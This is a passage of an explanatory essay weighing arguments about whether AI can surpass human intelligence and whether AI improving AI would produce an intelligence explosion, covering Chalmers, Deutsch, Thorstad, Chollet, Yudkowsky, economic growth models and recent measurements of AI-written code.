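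She suggests that much of the variation in human intelligence may come from harmful mutations. New mutations keep appearing and natural selection keeps removing them, so at any time some people carry more of them than others. This would produce a spread of ability no matter how hard it was to design a better brain, so AI designers can learn very little from the size of the spread.

If she is right about mutations, the human design also allows for people cleverer than anyone now living. Suppose that 1,000 places in the genome can each carry a variant that slightly lowers intelligence, that each variant has an even chance of being present, and that the effects add up. An average person carries 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16. The luckiest of eight billion people would still carry about 400, which would put that person a little over 6 standard deviations above average in intelligence.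 Someone with no harmful variants would be about 32 above. Grace doesn't make this calculation, and real effects are unlikely to keep adding up over such a distance, but it illustrates how far the best existing example of a design can be from the best possible one.

Grace thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely. She objects only to the inference that machines must cross the human range quickly.

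### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks machines can never be fundamentally more intelligent than people. He told Patel that this follows from one fact about hardware and one about explanations.

He says a human brain can run any program that any other computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory. People could overcome those limits by attaching to their brains the same technology that makes the machines fast.

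Deutsch disagrees with the astronomer Martin Rees, who believes that some ideas may be as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if understanding such an idea took special hardware, that hardware would have to be a kind of computer, and people could build an artificial version and add it to their brains. He concludes that human and artificial minds have the same range of possible thoughts.

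The argument relies on the Church–Turing thesis. In one form, the thesis is that a person following rules with pencil and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine, a very simple idealised computer with unlimited memory, can compute. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the thesis as the reason some experts consider the human level special, but notes that it assumes a person with infinite resources. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that real people have finite memories and can't completely reprogram their brains, so limits on quantity also limit which ideas they can hold. A person doing one step of a calculation per second would need about 32,000 years to do what a computer running a trillion steps per second does in one second, so they could follow each step and still not live long enough to understand the result.

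If Deutsch is right, no machine will have ideas that a suitably enlarged human mind could never grasp. That would rule out a superintelligence that is to people as people are to ants, at least if that means a difference in kind. It would not rule out superhuman intelligence in Chalmers's sense, because minds that can grasp the same ideas can still perform at very different levels.

Deutsch's own answers to Patel imply that one mind can be far ahead of another without having a wider range. By Patel's figures, 21 to 24 per cent of Americans are in the lowest band of a national literacy survey and can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answered that with so many people the cause must be software, by which he means their ideas, interests and culture, and that in the right circumstances they could learn quantum computing. Patel finds this hard to believe, because the IQ scores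 of identical twins who grow up in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested, without offering evidence, that some unknown trait might lead adults to treat both twins alike. If he is right, someone who can't add up a deposit slip has the same range as Deutsch, and a machine with that range could be as far ahead of Deutsch as he is of that person.

Adding hardware to people's brains wouldn't keep humans ahead of machines either. Someone would have to invent the hardware first, and Patel doubts this would be easy. By Chalmers's definition, anyone who kept up with the machines this way would also count as superhuman AI.

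Deutsch accepts that a machine could be generally intelligent. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that he took part in a discussion with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity, which physicists have been trying to do for about a century, and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch would find this convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The first machine he recognised as our equal by that test would already have done something that no person had managed.

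### Bringsjord's computability argument

Some problems are beyond every Turing machine, however long it runs. The best known is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord uses this kind of limit to argue against Chalmers. According to Chalmers, Bringsjord's main argument is that a system at the Turing level can never create one above it, so ordinary AI, which is at that level, can never lead to superintelligence. Bringsjord also argues that AI can't match people in the first place, because people are above the Turing level and AI is confined to it.

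The main argument would block the route to superintelligence, and the other would rule out human-level AI altogether. Chalmers makes four replies:

1. Intelligence doesn't depend only on which class of problems a system can compute. If people are at the Turing level, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that anyone is near the top of that level.
2. A Turing-level machine might be able to build something above the Turing level. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, the machine could observe them and put them to use.
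3. There is little reason to think that people are above the Turing level. Elsewhere Bringsjord appeals to Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Chalmers thinks such arguments fail.
4. If people are above it, something in nature must make this possible, and engineers might be able to use the same thing in a machine.

Two of these replies depend on what physics allows. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine. As far as anyone knows, a quantum computer could simulate any physical system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps extremely slowly. If so, engineers have no process available that would exceed this limit. But human brains are physical too, so the same limit would apply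 to them, and Chalmers's first reply would be enough by itself. Neither a mouse nor Einstein can solve the halting problem, so the difference in intelligence between them, which is the kind that matters here, doesn't depend on exceeding the limit.

### Hard problems and unpredictable systems

Many problems that a computer could solve in principle would take far too long. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible trips. With 60 there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹, which is close to common estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

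Some methods are faster than trying every trip, but in the worst cases the work they need still grows exponentially with the number of cities. If each extra city doubles the work, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more cities in the same time. On such problems, even an enormous advantage in computing power improves results only modestly.

Worst cases can be a poor guide to practical work, though. In 2006 a program found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip by exploiting the structure of the problem. Human experts rely on shortcuts too, and a machine needs only better shortcuts to beat them. Fox notes that machines might also reduce the computation some problems require, as quantum computers would for factoring large numbers.

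Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even an optimal reasoner would have limits. It would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game that started out unbalanced, such as a chess game it began without a queen. It might also be unable to predict chaotic systems, in which small errors grow rapidly. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40.

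The investor Martin Casado takes this kind of worry much further, saying that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe". In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Shapira takes him to mean that simulating the world is too hard for AI ever to become a superhuman engineer, and disagrees. Human engineers don't simulate the universe either. They use approximations and tests, and a machine with better ones could surpass them. Shapira thinks of intelligence as hitting very small, valuable targets in an enormous space of possibilities, which doesn't require a full simulation.

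Hardness and chaos would rule out a machine that knows everything, and they make some tasks nearly useless for comparing intelligence. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) gives the examples of driving, which greater intelligence would be unlikely to improve, and finding meaning in random noise. These limits would prevent superhuman intelligence only if they left people already close to the best possible performance at most intellectual work. Weather forecasting is a counterexample, because forecasts improved greatly once meteorologists had computers, even though weather is as chaotic as anything people try to predict.

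### Learning from people and learning from results

Ord also lists ceilings specific to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network far short of the best program. Training data may lack information about many skills, especially those people can't put into words. This last ceiling is the most relevant to language models, which first learn by predicting what people wrote.

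A system that learns purely by imitation is trained to do what a person would have done, including making the same mistakes, so a perfect imitator of an average chess player plays average chess. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's view that chatbots could become much better at imitating people without getting any closer to AI.

Imitators can still do somewhat better than the people they learn from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained chess models on the games of online players rated at most 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. Such a model normally picks each move about as often as its players would. When the researchers made the models strongly favour the most probable move, the 1,000 and 1,300 models played at a rating of about 1,500, better than anyone they had learned from.

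The method works like a vote. If nine players each have a 60 per cent chance of finding the better of two moves, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them finds it 73 per cent of the time. With 101 players, the figure is about 98 per cent. But the third model did not surpass its players, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in their games. A vote corrects mistakes that people make separately, but it can't correct mistakes they all make or produce a strategy that none of them knows.

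Learning from results doesn't have this limit. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and started with random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, learning from which side won, and then beat the version that had defeated Lee, winning all 100 games. A comparison network trained to predict human experts' moves did so more accurately than AlphaGo Zero, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

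Unlike Go, most work doesn't have fixed rules and a clear winner. Language models have improved rapidly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Ord suggests that without such a check, performance may plateau even with unlimited computing power. Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reports that LeCun thinks the problem is more basic. He calls language models a dead end for superintelligence because they are limited by language and don't understand the physical world. He wants to train systems on video instead, so he is predicting that one method will fail, not that machines in general are limited.

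The sociologist Harry Collins, in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, draws a similar line between closed and open problems. He accepts that machines with clean data or fixed rules can make discoveries that people lack the speed or endurance to make. But scientists also have to agree on what counts as data and invent words for things they didn't expect, which he thinks requires belonging to the scientific community. He objects that BACON, a 1980s program said to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, was given data that already fitted the laws. If he is right, machines could be superhuman at protein folding but never make a discovery that needs a new concept, so they would not surpass people at everything. By contrast, Clark, who helps run a company that sells AI, says it is beginning to work at the frontier of science, sometimes autonomously.

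A machine could surpass the human level even without an automatic check on its work. People can often recognise better work than they could produce, so their judgements can train a machine to outperform them, at least until it produces work they can't assess. A machine can also learn from real-world results, such as whether an experiment succeeds or a customer buys a product, though these are slow to arrive and often hard to interpret.

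### Machines against people

Mathematics offers one of the clearest comparisons. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that professional mathematicians wrote for the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems.

The implicit human standard for Tier 4 is a group of specialists, each of whom could answer a problem in their own field. An individual mathematician would probably do far worse on the whole set. Epoch's *Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?* (2025) describes a competition on easier problems from the same series. Eight teams of experts and exceptional students solved 19 per cent on average in four and a half hours, and 35 per cent of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22 per cent, more than the average team but less than the teams combined. Later models are stronger, but the questions all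 have definite, known answers, so they do not test deciding what to ask, which is much of a mathematician's work.

A machine could give stronger evidence of ability above the human level by solving a problem that no one has been able to solve. Collins's article mentions OpenAI's report that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and adds that many mathematicians have criticised the claim.

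ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests almost the opposite ability. Each of its environments is a small game without instructions, and the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, so even a machine with a perfect score would only have matched people at these games.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given some personal details about its opponents, it was more persuasive than the human debaters about 64 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Persuasion has no fixed rules and no proof to check, so this result counts against the idea that machines can surpass people only in closed problems. However, the human debaters were ordinary people recruited online, not professional persuaders.

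Machines are still weaker than people at learning from experience. Although Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) that models still lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and that people who think a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong". An employee who has spent six months in a job has usually learned a lot that nobody wrote down. A model that can't do the same may be worse at the job even if it beats that employee at every separate test of skill.

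High scores can also exaggerate a machine's lead. Ord gives the example of measuring a system by how long it works, on average, before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99 per cent of tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right fails about once in 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, this measure rises towards infinity, even though the system has only become reliable at one kind of task. Ord makes a similar point about the time horizon used by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The system might still be less creative than a person, or need far more examples to learn something new.

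## Whether each improvement makes the next one possible

Even if intelligence can go well beyond the human level, something has to get machines there. Good expected machines to do it themselves. He reasoned that if people design a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can design a machine better than itself, which can then do the same.

This gives an endless series of machines, each more intelligent than the last, but the total gain might still be small. For example, the sequence 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on keeps rising but never passes 120. For his amplification step, Chalmers therefore gave a more careful version of the argument, in which every gain has a minimum size.

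### Chalmers's induction

He calls the first superhuman system AI₁ and its creator, human or artificial, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is *δ* (delta), and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least *δ*. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument runs:

1. If there is superhuman intelligence, there is an AI₁.
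2. For every *n* above 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, if there is superhuman intelligence, then absent defeaters there will be superintelligence.

Step 1 is true by definition. Step 3 holds if each gain is a fixed percentage and superintelligence means a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on step 2, which assumes the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

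To see how the thesis works, let *D*(*x*) be the intelligence of the best system that a designer of intelligence *x* can create. The thesis is that whenever *y* is greater than *x*,

*D*(*y*) ÷ *D*(*x*) ≥ *y* ÷ *x*.

It follows that *D*(*x*) ÷ *x* never falls as designers become more intelligent. If people have an intelligence of 100 and can create a system with an intelligence of 110, the ratio starts at 1.1. Each system can then create one at least 1.1 times as intelligent as itself, so the systems pass a hundred times the human level within 49 generations.

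The thesis doesn't guarantee that the series of improvements starts. If human intelligence is 100 and the best system people could create had an intelligence of 90, the ratio would be 0.9. The thesis could still hold exactly, but each generation would be less intelligent than the last, falling from 90 to 81 to about 73. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff, and the extension step has to rule it out before the amplification step can begin.

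The induction also leaves out how long each generation takes. At two years per generation, 49 generations take 98 years, and at six months they take about 25. Chalmers supports the "soon after" in his conclusion by adding that superhuman systems will run on hardware much faster than brains.

Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of system that people can build, even if it is false of most possible minds. It also needs to hold for only one value of *δ*, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. In principle, the series could even begin with a system less intelligent than people, as long as it could improve itself, though Chalmers thinks people are the clearest case of a system with that ability.

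### How quickly the gains shrink

Chalmers himself gives an example of how the thesis might fail. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might lead to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so the machines would level off about 21 per cent above where they started. They would make most of that gain in the first three generations.

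Chalmers quotes the same objection from McDermott's *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), that a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers answers that McDermott has overlooked the definitions, which require every step in the induction to be at least *δ*, so the steps cannot shrink in this way.

That reply keeps the argument valid but gives no reason to expect large gains. If the gains shrink below *δ*, some AIₙ cannot create an AIₙ₊₁, and step 2 is false. Chalmers accepts that people can question step 2. He claims only that McDermott's mathematical point is no reason to reject it.

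McDermott's point is also weaker than it looks, because a limit can be very high. Suppose the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is a fixed share of the one before:

| Each gain, as a share of the one before | Where intelligence levels off (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 98% | about 130 |
| 99% | about 17,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

If each gain is 99 per cent of the one before, the gains shrink exponentially, as McDermott supposes, yet the machines pass a hundred times the starting level in the 65th generation, compared with the 49th if gains stay at 10 per cent. A sceptic therefore has to show that gains will shrink quickly. However, growth without a limit can still be extremely slow. If the first gain is 10 per cent and the later ones are a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence eventually passes every level, but takes about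 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to rise a hundredfold.

McDermott also objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers agrees that one method is unlikely to lead all the way from human-level AI to superintelligence. He uses extendible methods only in the extension step, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

### Evidence for the thesis

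Chalmers offers only one example as direct evidence. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability separated Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who would design nothing important. If anything, he thinks, designers who are 10 per cent more capable will make breakthroughs that raise the next generation's capability by much more than 10 per cent.

Thorstad finds several faults in the example. It comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it is a poor guide to what happens after many generations of improvement. It also switches between intelligence and design ability, although in Thorstad's view many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Finally, the machines Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything.

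These criticisms leave the thesis with very little support from history. But Thorstad asks for too much when he says that one observation cannot show that growth will continue indefinitely. Chalmers's argument needs the thesis to hold only for 49 successive gains of 10 per cent, or for seven doublings.

A parody of Good's argument makes the lack of evidence easier to see. Chalmers recounts that during a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience remarked that what is true of designing machines may also be true of teaching people. Chalmers develops the parallel by defining a superteacher as someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is part of a teacher's work, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a "teaching explosion".

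Nobody expects teachers who train better teachers to set off an explosion in teaching ability, and Chalmers suggests where that reasoning goes wrong. It isn't clear that people can train the first superteacher. Even if they can, a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the capacity of the pupils' brains probably brings diminishing returns. AI designers have more freedom because they can enlarge a system and copy whatever it has learned, while every new teacher has to learn from scratch. But these are facts about software and computers. Good's wording applies equally well to teachers, so it can't establish an explosion in either case by itself.

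### A model from economics

Economists have a model of research in which they can vary the strength of these effects. Charles Jones introduced a version of it in 1995 to explain technological growth, and Ord describes how researchers have since applied it to AI. With slightly different letters, it is:

d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *S*^*φ* × *E*^*λ*

- *S* is the capability of the best technology, here AI, and d*S*/d*t* is how much it rises per year.
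- *E* is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- *c* is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* (lambda) reflects how well researchers add up. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. It is usually lower, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- *φ* (phi) reflects how past progress affects further progress. If it is above 0, earlier discoveries help more than they hinder. If it is below 0, researchers have used up so many of the easy ideas that the same effort achieves less each year.

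As long as people do the research, *E* depends on how many researchers there are. Once machines do it, *E* depends on *S*. Suppose that *S* measures how efficiently AI software uses its computers and that a developer has a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the developer run twice as many artificial researchers, so *E* is proportional to *S*. Putting this into the equation gives

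d*S*/d*t* = *k* × *S*^(*φ* + *λ*),

where *k* combines the constants. Everything now depends on whether *φ* + *λ* is above or below 1. In the following cases, *S* starts at 1 and is initially growing at 10 per cent a year, and *λ* is 0.75.

| *φ* | *φ* + *λ* | Years for the first three doublings | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 8.3, then 11.7, then 16.6 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 6.9 each | 46 |
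| 0.75 | 1.5 | 5.9, then 4.1, then 2.9 | 18 |

In the first case, *S* equals (1 + *t*/20)² after *t* years. Its percentage growth rate falls over time, but *S* has no upper limit. The second case is exponential growth, which Chalmers's induction also produces if every generation takes equally long and brings the same percentage gain. In the third case, *S* equals 1 ÷ (1 − *t*/20)², and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

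*S* becomes infinite in year 20 under that last formula. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen, but he thinks such a formula could still describe AI well over a large range before other factors dominate. He particularly emphasizes the generation time, which is the time from one system to its successor. If training and testing a new system always takes at least three months, growth can't become infinite, though it can still be extremely fast if each generation brings a large enough gain.

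Growth formulas of this kind have failed before, and Thorstad uses one case as a warning. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted such a formula to world population, and the formula gave an infinite population in 2026. Population had been growing faster and faster for a long time, but by 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

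Ord acknowledges that the model also leaves out increases in the level of intelligence. If *S* is the efficiency of software, doubling it gives the developer twice as much labour at the same level of intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says that nobody has yet modelled an intelligence explosion in this way. He regards the model as something like a lower bound, since the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but the model doesn't account for how hard that would be.

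### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The fish near the surface are easy to fool and get caught first, leaving deeper, warier ones that take longer to catch. He argues that artificial researchers would have the same trouble, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

In some fields, research spending has become less productive over time. In the 1950s, drug companies won American approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s, that figure had fallen to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent.

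Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. For decades engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who calculated that research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chipmakers kept up the pace only by putting about eighteen times as much effort into research.

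Drugs and wheat, however, don't do the research that improves them. When a product does its own research, research effort rises as the product improves, and growth keeps up only if effort rises fast enough. In the model, *φ* + *λ* is above 1 if each doubling of capability less than doubles the effort needed to keep growing at the same rate. Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold over 43 years, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If chips had done their own research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, each doubling would have supplied 100 per cent more effort, and Moore's law would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

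Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the feedback loop in AI software against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It concludes that software has probably been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown, which favours acceleration.

Thorstad can reply with his claim that intelligence does not grow in proportion to measures like transistor counts. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear improvements in performance.

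The chess result depends heavily on the scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points of advantage multiplies the odds of winning by ten, and a steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. This is the problem of rescaling again, and it makes "linear" progress less damaging to the case for acceleration than it sounds. Thorstad's broader point still holds, though. To get acceleration in the chip example, each doubling of transistors would have to increase the amount of useful research by more than 14 per cent. Whether it would depends on how much better the machines become at research, which nobody can tell from a transistor count.

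The same doubt affects Bostrom's model of an explosion. In the model, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom gets faster-than-exponential growth by supposing that capability had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought roughly matched Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. With effort rising 14 per cent per doubling, the correction to Bostrom's result is modest if capability keeps pace with hardware, but it could invalidate the result if capability lags far behind.

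Thorstad also concedes that diminishing productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people now know. He argues against growth over many orders of magnitude. Building a machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent person might take only a small advance beyond human-level AI.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

One slow part can hold back a whole process. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues: if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation and not the rest, the whole computation can never run more than ten times faster. In general,

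overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*u* + (1 − *u*) ÷ *s*),

where *u* is the share of the original time that goes on parts nobody can speed up and *s* is how many times faster the other parts become. With *u* at 0.1 and *s* at 1,000, the overall speed-up is 9.9.

Yudkowsky makes guesses that fit this formula in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same, and suggests that progress might be only 50 times faster because they would still have to wait for experiments. For that to be right, researchers today would have to spend only about 2 per cent of their time waiting. This seems low for people who may wait weeks for a large model to train, unless they could learn most of what they need from small,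 quick experiments, as Yudkowsky expects them to.

Hardware improvements also face physical and financial limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing in more of them creates too much heat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature eventually run out of energy or some other resource, but he thinks foreseeable supplies will last for many generations of superhuman systems, and that those systems will find new supplies.

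Yudkowsky says that people often respond to obstacles by going around them, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200. Thorstad accepts that this will sometimes work, but expects growth to slow while people or machines look for a way around. A five-year delay to build power stations, for example, would refute some writers' forecast that superintelligence will arrive within days of the first superhuman machine, but it would fit easily into the decades that Chalmers allows.

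Interconnects' more recent *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction will prevent an explosion. It expects AI to bring huge social changes within a few years, but with progress closer to linear than exponential. It argues that an explosion requires models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the loop to keep running without losing efficiency. The last condition is stricter than necessary. In the economic model, a *λ* of 0.75 means that the loop loses efficiency every time it adds researchers, but growth still accelerates if *φ* is high enough.

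### Environment and culture

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, argues in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence comes from a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to picture a mind that makes itself more intelligent. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. Chollet thinks improving only the brain would help little, like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and changing nothing else.

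Chollet applies this to AI design, arguing that no individual could build a machine as intelligent as a human. If people ever build one, it will have taken a civilisation, with its books, computers and accumulated mathematics. He concludes that a superhuman AI couldn't build a better AI by itself either, and that our brains were never much of a bottleneck.

Yudkowsky replies in the MIRI essay that Chollet's argument about environments would also imply that people can't greatly outperform chimpanzees, who have environments too. He agrees that every mind needs some experience to learn from, but says it doesn't follow that it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero needed only three days to surpass people at Go. Chollet had also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that the mathematician John von Neumann didn't have a brain a hundred times larger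 than other people's, or one that ran 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from his career about a machine with those advantages.

The comparison with chimpanzees refutes the claim that better brains make no difference. It also partly supports Chollet, because people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they had the culture to produce writing or rockets. But a machine doesn't have to wait for culture to accumulate, since developers can train it on much of what people have already written. To go beyond that, it would need to do new research, and Go is a poor guide to how quickly a machine could do that. AlphaGo Zero could practise so quickly because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas nobody can simulate most of biology that way.

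Chollet also makes a historical argument in an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*. He claims that science advances linearly, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation builds on the last. He predicts that a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless people gave it exponentially more computing power, and that even then it might make only linear progress. In the later essay, he adds that physicists didn't achieve more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

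The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who likes parts of Chollet's case, disagrees with this part. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to do more science. For example, quantum physics led to better computers, which physicists now use to run simulations. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames bureaucracy and the need to educate each new scientist from scratch. He doesn't expect either to slow down a single artificial mind.

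It is hard to say who is right without a unit of scientific progress. Moore's law, for example, is linear if we count doublings but exponential if we count transistors. If each decade of steady progress in physics multiplies what engineers can do by the same amount, science can advance linearly while technology grows exponentially. Chollet's observation about the growing number of scientists is harder to explain away, but it raises the same issue as Thorstad's fishing pond, and the answer depends on whether artificial researchers would multiply faster than the problems got harder.

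### Speed and copies

Even if the sceptics are right about quality, and machines level off 21 per cent above the most intelligent person, developers could still run them faster and run more of them. Chalmers argues that this would be "quite close to a singularity", even on McDermott's assumptions. His example is an imaginary being that does the work of the Manhattan Project in one second. The project's five years contain about 158 million seconds, so the being would be equivalent to hundreds of geniuses thinking about 158 million times faster than people. At a million times human speed, they would need a little over two and a half minutes to do the same work.

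That covers only the thinking. The real project also required building reactors and factories and waiting for them to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have finished that in a second. It would help most with work that people do mostly in their heads or on computers, such as mathematics and software.

Adding copies of a machine researcher may speed up progress less than making it faster. In the economic model, ten times as many researchers with a *λ* of 0.75 make only 5.6 times as much progress, because they get in each other's way. Ten times the speed could bring the full tenfold gain, if their experiments ran faster too. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game that Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky uses the game to show how badly human brains combine, but it is also a reason not to expect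 large numbers to make up for a lack of quality. Copies of a machine might combine better than people, since they could share everything they learned.

Faster machines could also improve the quality of their successors sooner, depending on what was limiting that improvement. In the slowest case of the economic model, machines took 180 years to become a hundred times as capable. If the whole process, including the experiments, ran 50 times faster, it would take less than four years. But if gains halve each generation, as in Chalmers's example, the total gain levels off at 21 per cent, and a 50-fold speedup only gets the machines to that level sooner.

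## What has been measured of AI improving AI

The growth model in the last section depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and whether better AI speeds it up more. Nobody could measure either until recently.

A single increase in speed doesn't make a process recursive. Suppose AI tools let a company's researchers make what used to be a year's progress in six months. If the tools never help more than that, progress is faster but steady, as it might be after the company hired more people. In a recursive process, each new generation of models would shorten the time again, perhaps to four months and then to two. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep the acceleration going.

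Most published figures measure something more basic than AI improving AI, such as how much code AI writes. More code helps only if it leads to more or better experiments, and those experiments lead to better models. Researchers can lose some of the gain, for example while they wait for a colleague to review the code or for computers to become free.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave figures on how the company uses Claude, its family of models, to develop new versions of Claude. By May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

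Anthropic says that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the work also wouldn't have been done without Claude. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't speed up the next model by four years, because nobody had planned to spend that long on them.

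Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the code still implies a large gain (Kwa, 2026). He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as those people wrote before 2025, and concludes from several economic models that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree and that only Claude has checked his mathematics.

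A simple case shows why the argument has some force. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could at most double the number of projects, and with it the amount of useful code. Code output rose eightfold, so one of those assumptions must be wrong. If more code can instead partly replace the other work, then under a standard formula total output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's old share of the researcher's time. That is 2.8 times the old output for a share of a half, 2 times for a third, and 1.5 times for a fifth.

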